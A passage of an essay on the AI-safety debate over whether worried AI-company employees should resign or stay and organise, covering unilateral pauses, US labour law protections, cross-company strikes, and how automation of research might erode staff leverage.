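The blogger Scott Alexander started a larger argument with his post *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", his name for the view that worried employees should quit and worried companies should stop, even if their competitors carry on. According to Zvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts that it will happen. His fallback is for the companies most worried about AI to get ahead, use their lead to make their models safe, and release them only when less careful competitors are about to catch up. A campaign to make worried employees quit would deprive those companies of staff they would need.

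Whether this is right depends heavily on how likely the fallback is to work. Suppose mass resignations raise the chance of a global pause from 20% to 25%, but cut the fallback's chance of success by a tenth because the careful companies lose good people. Suppose also that a pause would always prevent a catastrophe.

| Fallback's chance of success | Overall chance of avoiding catastrophe if staff stay | If they resign |
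|---|---|---|
| 90%, or 81% after resignations | 92% | about 86% |
| 10%, or 9% after resignations | 28% | about 32% |

In an exchange Zvi quotes, Alexander said a really good version of his fallback would have at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka replied that it was "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Two people with these views could give Ines opposite advice even if they agreed on everything else.

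Zvi accepts that resignations could hurt the fallback if everyone who is worried left, but he thinks a few more public resignations would probably help both plans. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, goes further in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He thinks Alexander's fallback is much the same as openly nationalist calls to win the AI race, since both assume that the good side has to get there first. Alexander answered that he would only use the fallback if nobody could agree on a pause. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as preferring a pause that includes governments, with a pause among the companies that worry most as his second choice.

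Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute thinks the people in this dispute underrate what a single company can do. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop training more capable models, move the researchers to alignment and product work, and resume if nobody else follows. This would keep worried staff at the company and limit how far it fell behind. Alexander considers it easier to get a company to promise to pause if others do than to get it to pause alone. Irving disagrees, because keeping such a promise would require acting on ambiguous evidence about what competitors were doing, which companies rarely do.

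Ines could demand what Irving proposes without resigning first, but she would still need enough support from colleagues for the executives to care.

### Unions and other staff organisations

In a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander encourages employees who stay to organise, which he thinks they could do without a formal union. The National Labor Relations Act, the main US law on organising at work, protects "concerted activity" by as few as two workers. A company can't fire people for belonging to such a group, planning demands together or striking over their working conditions. He argues that the law would cover some safety demands, such as protection for whistleblowers or more staff for a safety team. He thinks it would also cover demands about automating AI research, because automation threatens the researchers' own jobs.

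Alexander admits that the law has serious limits:

- Employees who strike over an issue unrelated to their working conditions can lose their protection against being fired.
- Even in a lawful strike, the company can hire replacements and then refuse to take the strikers back because their jobs are filled.
- The argument that human extinction would worsen working conditions probably fails, because the harm would have to fall on the workplace more than on everything else.
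- An official union can force the company to bargain, but it needs the support of a majority and has less freedom to campaign on issues beyond the workplace.

The Act also excludes supervisors, so it might not protect people who lead safety teams, including some whose objections have the most influence.

Alexander argues that AI researchers hardly need the law, because companies can't easily replace them and firing a dozen of them would make national news. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October is a reason for caution. The company attracted a great deal of bad publicity but has not reversed the decision. A company that is willing to lose three researchers may still be unwilling to lose 100.

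Alexander's most ambitious idea is for staff at different companies to bargain together. Suppose OpenAI's executives want to build a model that reveals less of its reasoning, and say that Anthropic will build one if they don't. OpenAI's staff could threaten to strike if their company builds the model, and ask Anthropic's staff to make the same threat. Each company would then have less reason to fear that the other would race ahead. Isaac and Conger report that companies fear antitrust trouble if they agree among themselves to slow down, and Alexander thinks agreements between unions get less scrutiny. But he concedes that this example may be on the edge of what is legal, particularly if it looks like a disguised deal between the two chief executives. Even if both companies held back, Meta or DeepSeek could build such a model.

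Very few technology workers have organised so far. Union membership is about 6% in the US private sector and 1.3% in professional and technical services, according to Andrias. She suggests that good pay and identification with the company's mission explain part of the gap, but that employees who believe in the mission may feel particularly betrayed when the company abandons it. Google DeepMind's UK staff voted to unionise in May 2026, largely because of military work. The vote, which Lovely describes as a first for a frontier AI company, didn't stop Google's deal with the Pentagon.

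Employees may be more willing to lend support when an issue affects them directly. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against the company's collection of their computer activity to train AI. An organisation built on complaints like this could later support safety demands, but it could also put its members' jobs and shares first and oppose a delay that Ines wanted.

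### Whether the leverage will last

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also urges employees to act soon. He warns that AI could start making researchers obsolete as early as 2027, after which they may never have as much leverage again. Lovely similarly argues that if researchers succeed in automating their own work, they will lose their bargaining power before everyone else does.

Automation would weaken a strike if AI could do the strikers' work. If 1,000 researchers share a company's research equally and 100 of them strike, the company loses 10% of its research output. If AI later does 90% of the research and the 1,000 researchers split the rest equally, a strike by the same 100 people reduces output by only 1%.

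But the remaining human work may be harder to do without. If every training run still needs one of 20 specialists, those 20 could stop all training runs by striking together. Automation might concentrate leverage in a few people before eliminating it. Twenty people can coordinate more easily than 1,000, but a company can also more easily pay them to drop their demands, much as Google persuaded DeepMind's founders to stay.

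The evidence so far fits either outcome. Anthropic is relying more on AI agents and less on junior recruits, but International Business Times reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Future pay will be a useful test, because companies that expected to replace experienced researchers within a year would have little reason to keep offering them large share grants that vest over several years. Outsiders could also check whether losing a research team delays a company's next model by less than it used to.

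Some staff influence doesn't depend on scarce skills. Anthropic could easily have replaced Coxon after four months, and nobody suggested that losing his labour would slow the company down. People listened because he had worked on the models and had given up money to talk about them. Employees can keep this kind of influence after AI has taken over most of the research, if they still see what the systems are doing. But if a few executives and many AI agents run the research, there may be hardly anyone left who could resign and describe it.

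Staff could use their present leverage to obtain protections that would outlast it. Alexander proposes, among other demands, a fixed date by which companies must give independent evaluators the same access as employees. A threat to strike may be enough to win that in 2026. If a contract or law then prevents companies from withdrawing the access, evaluators will keep it even if the researchers become replaceable.
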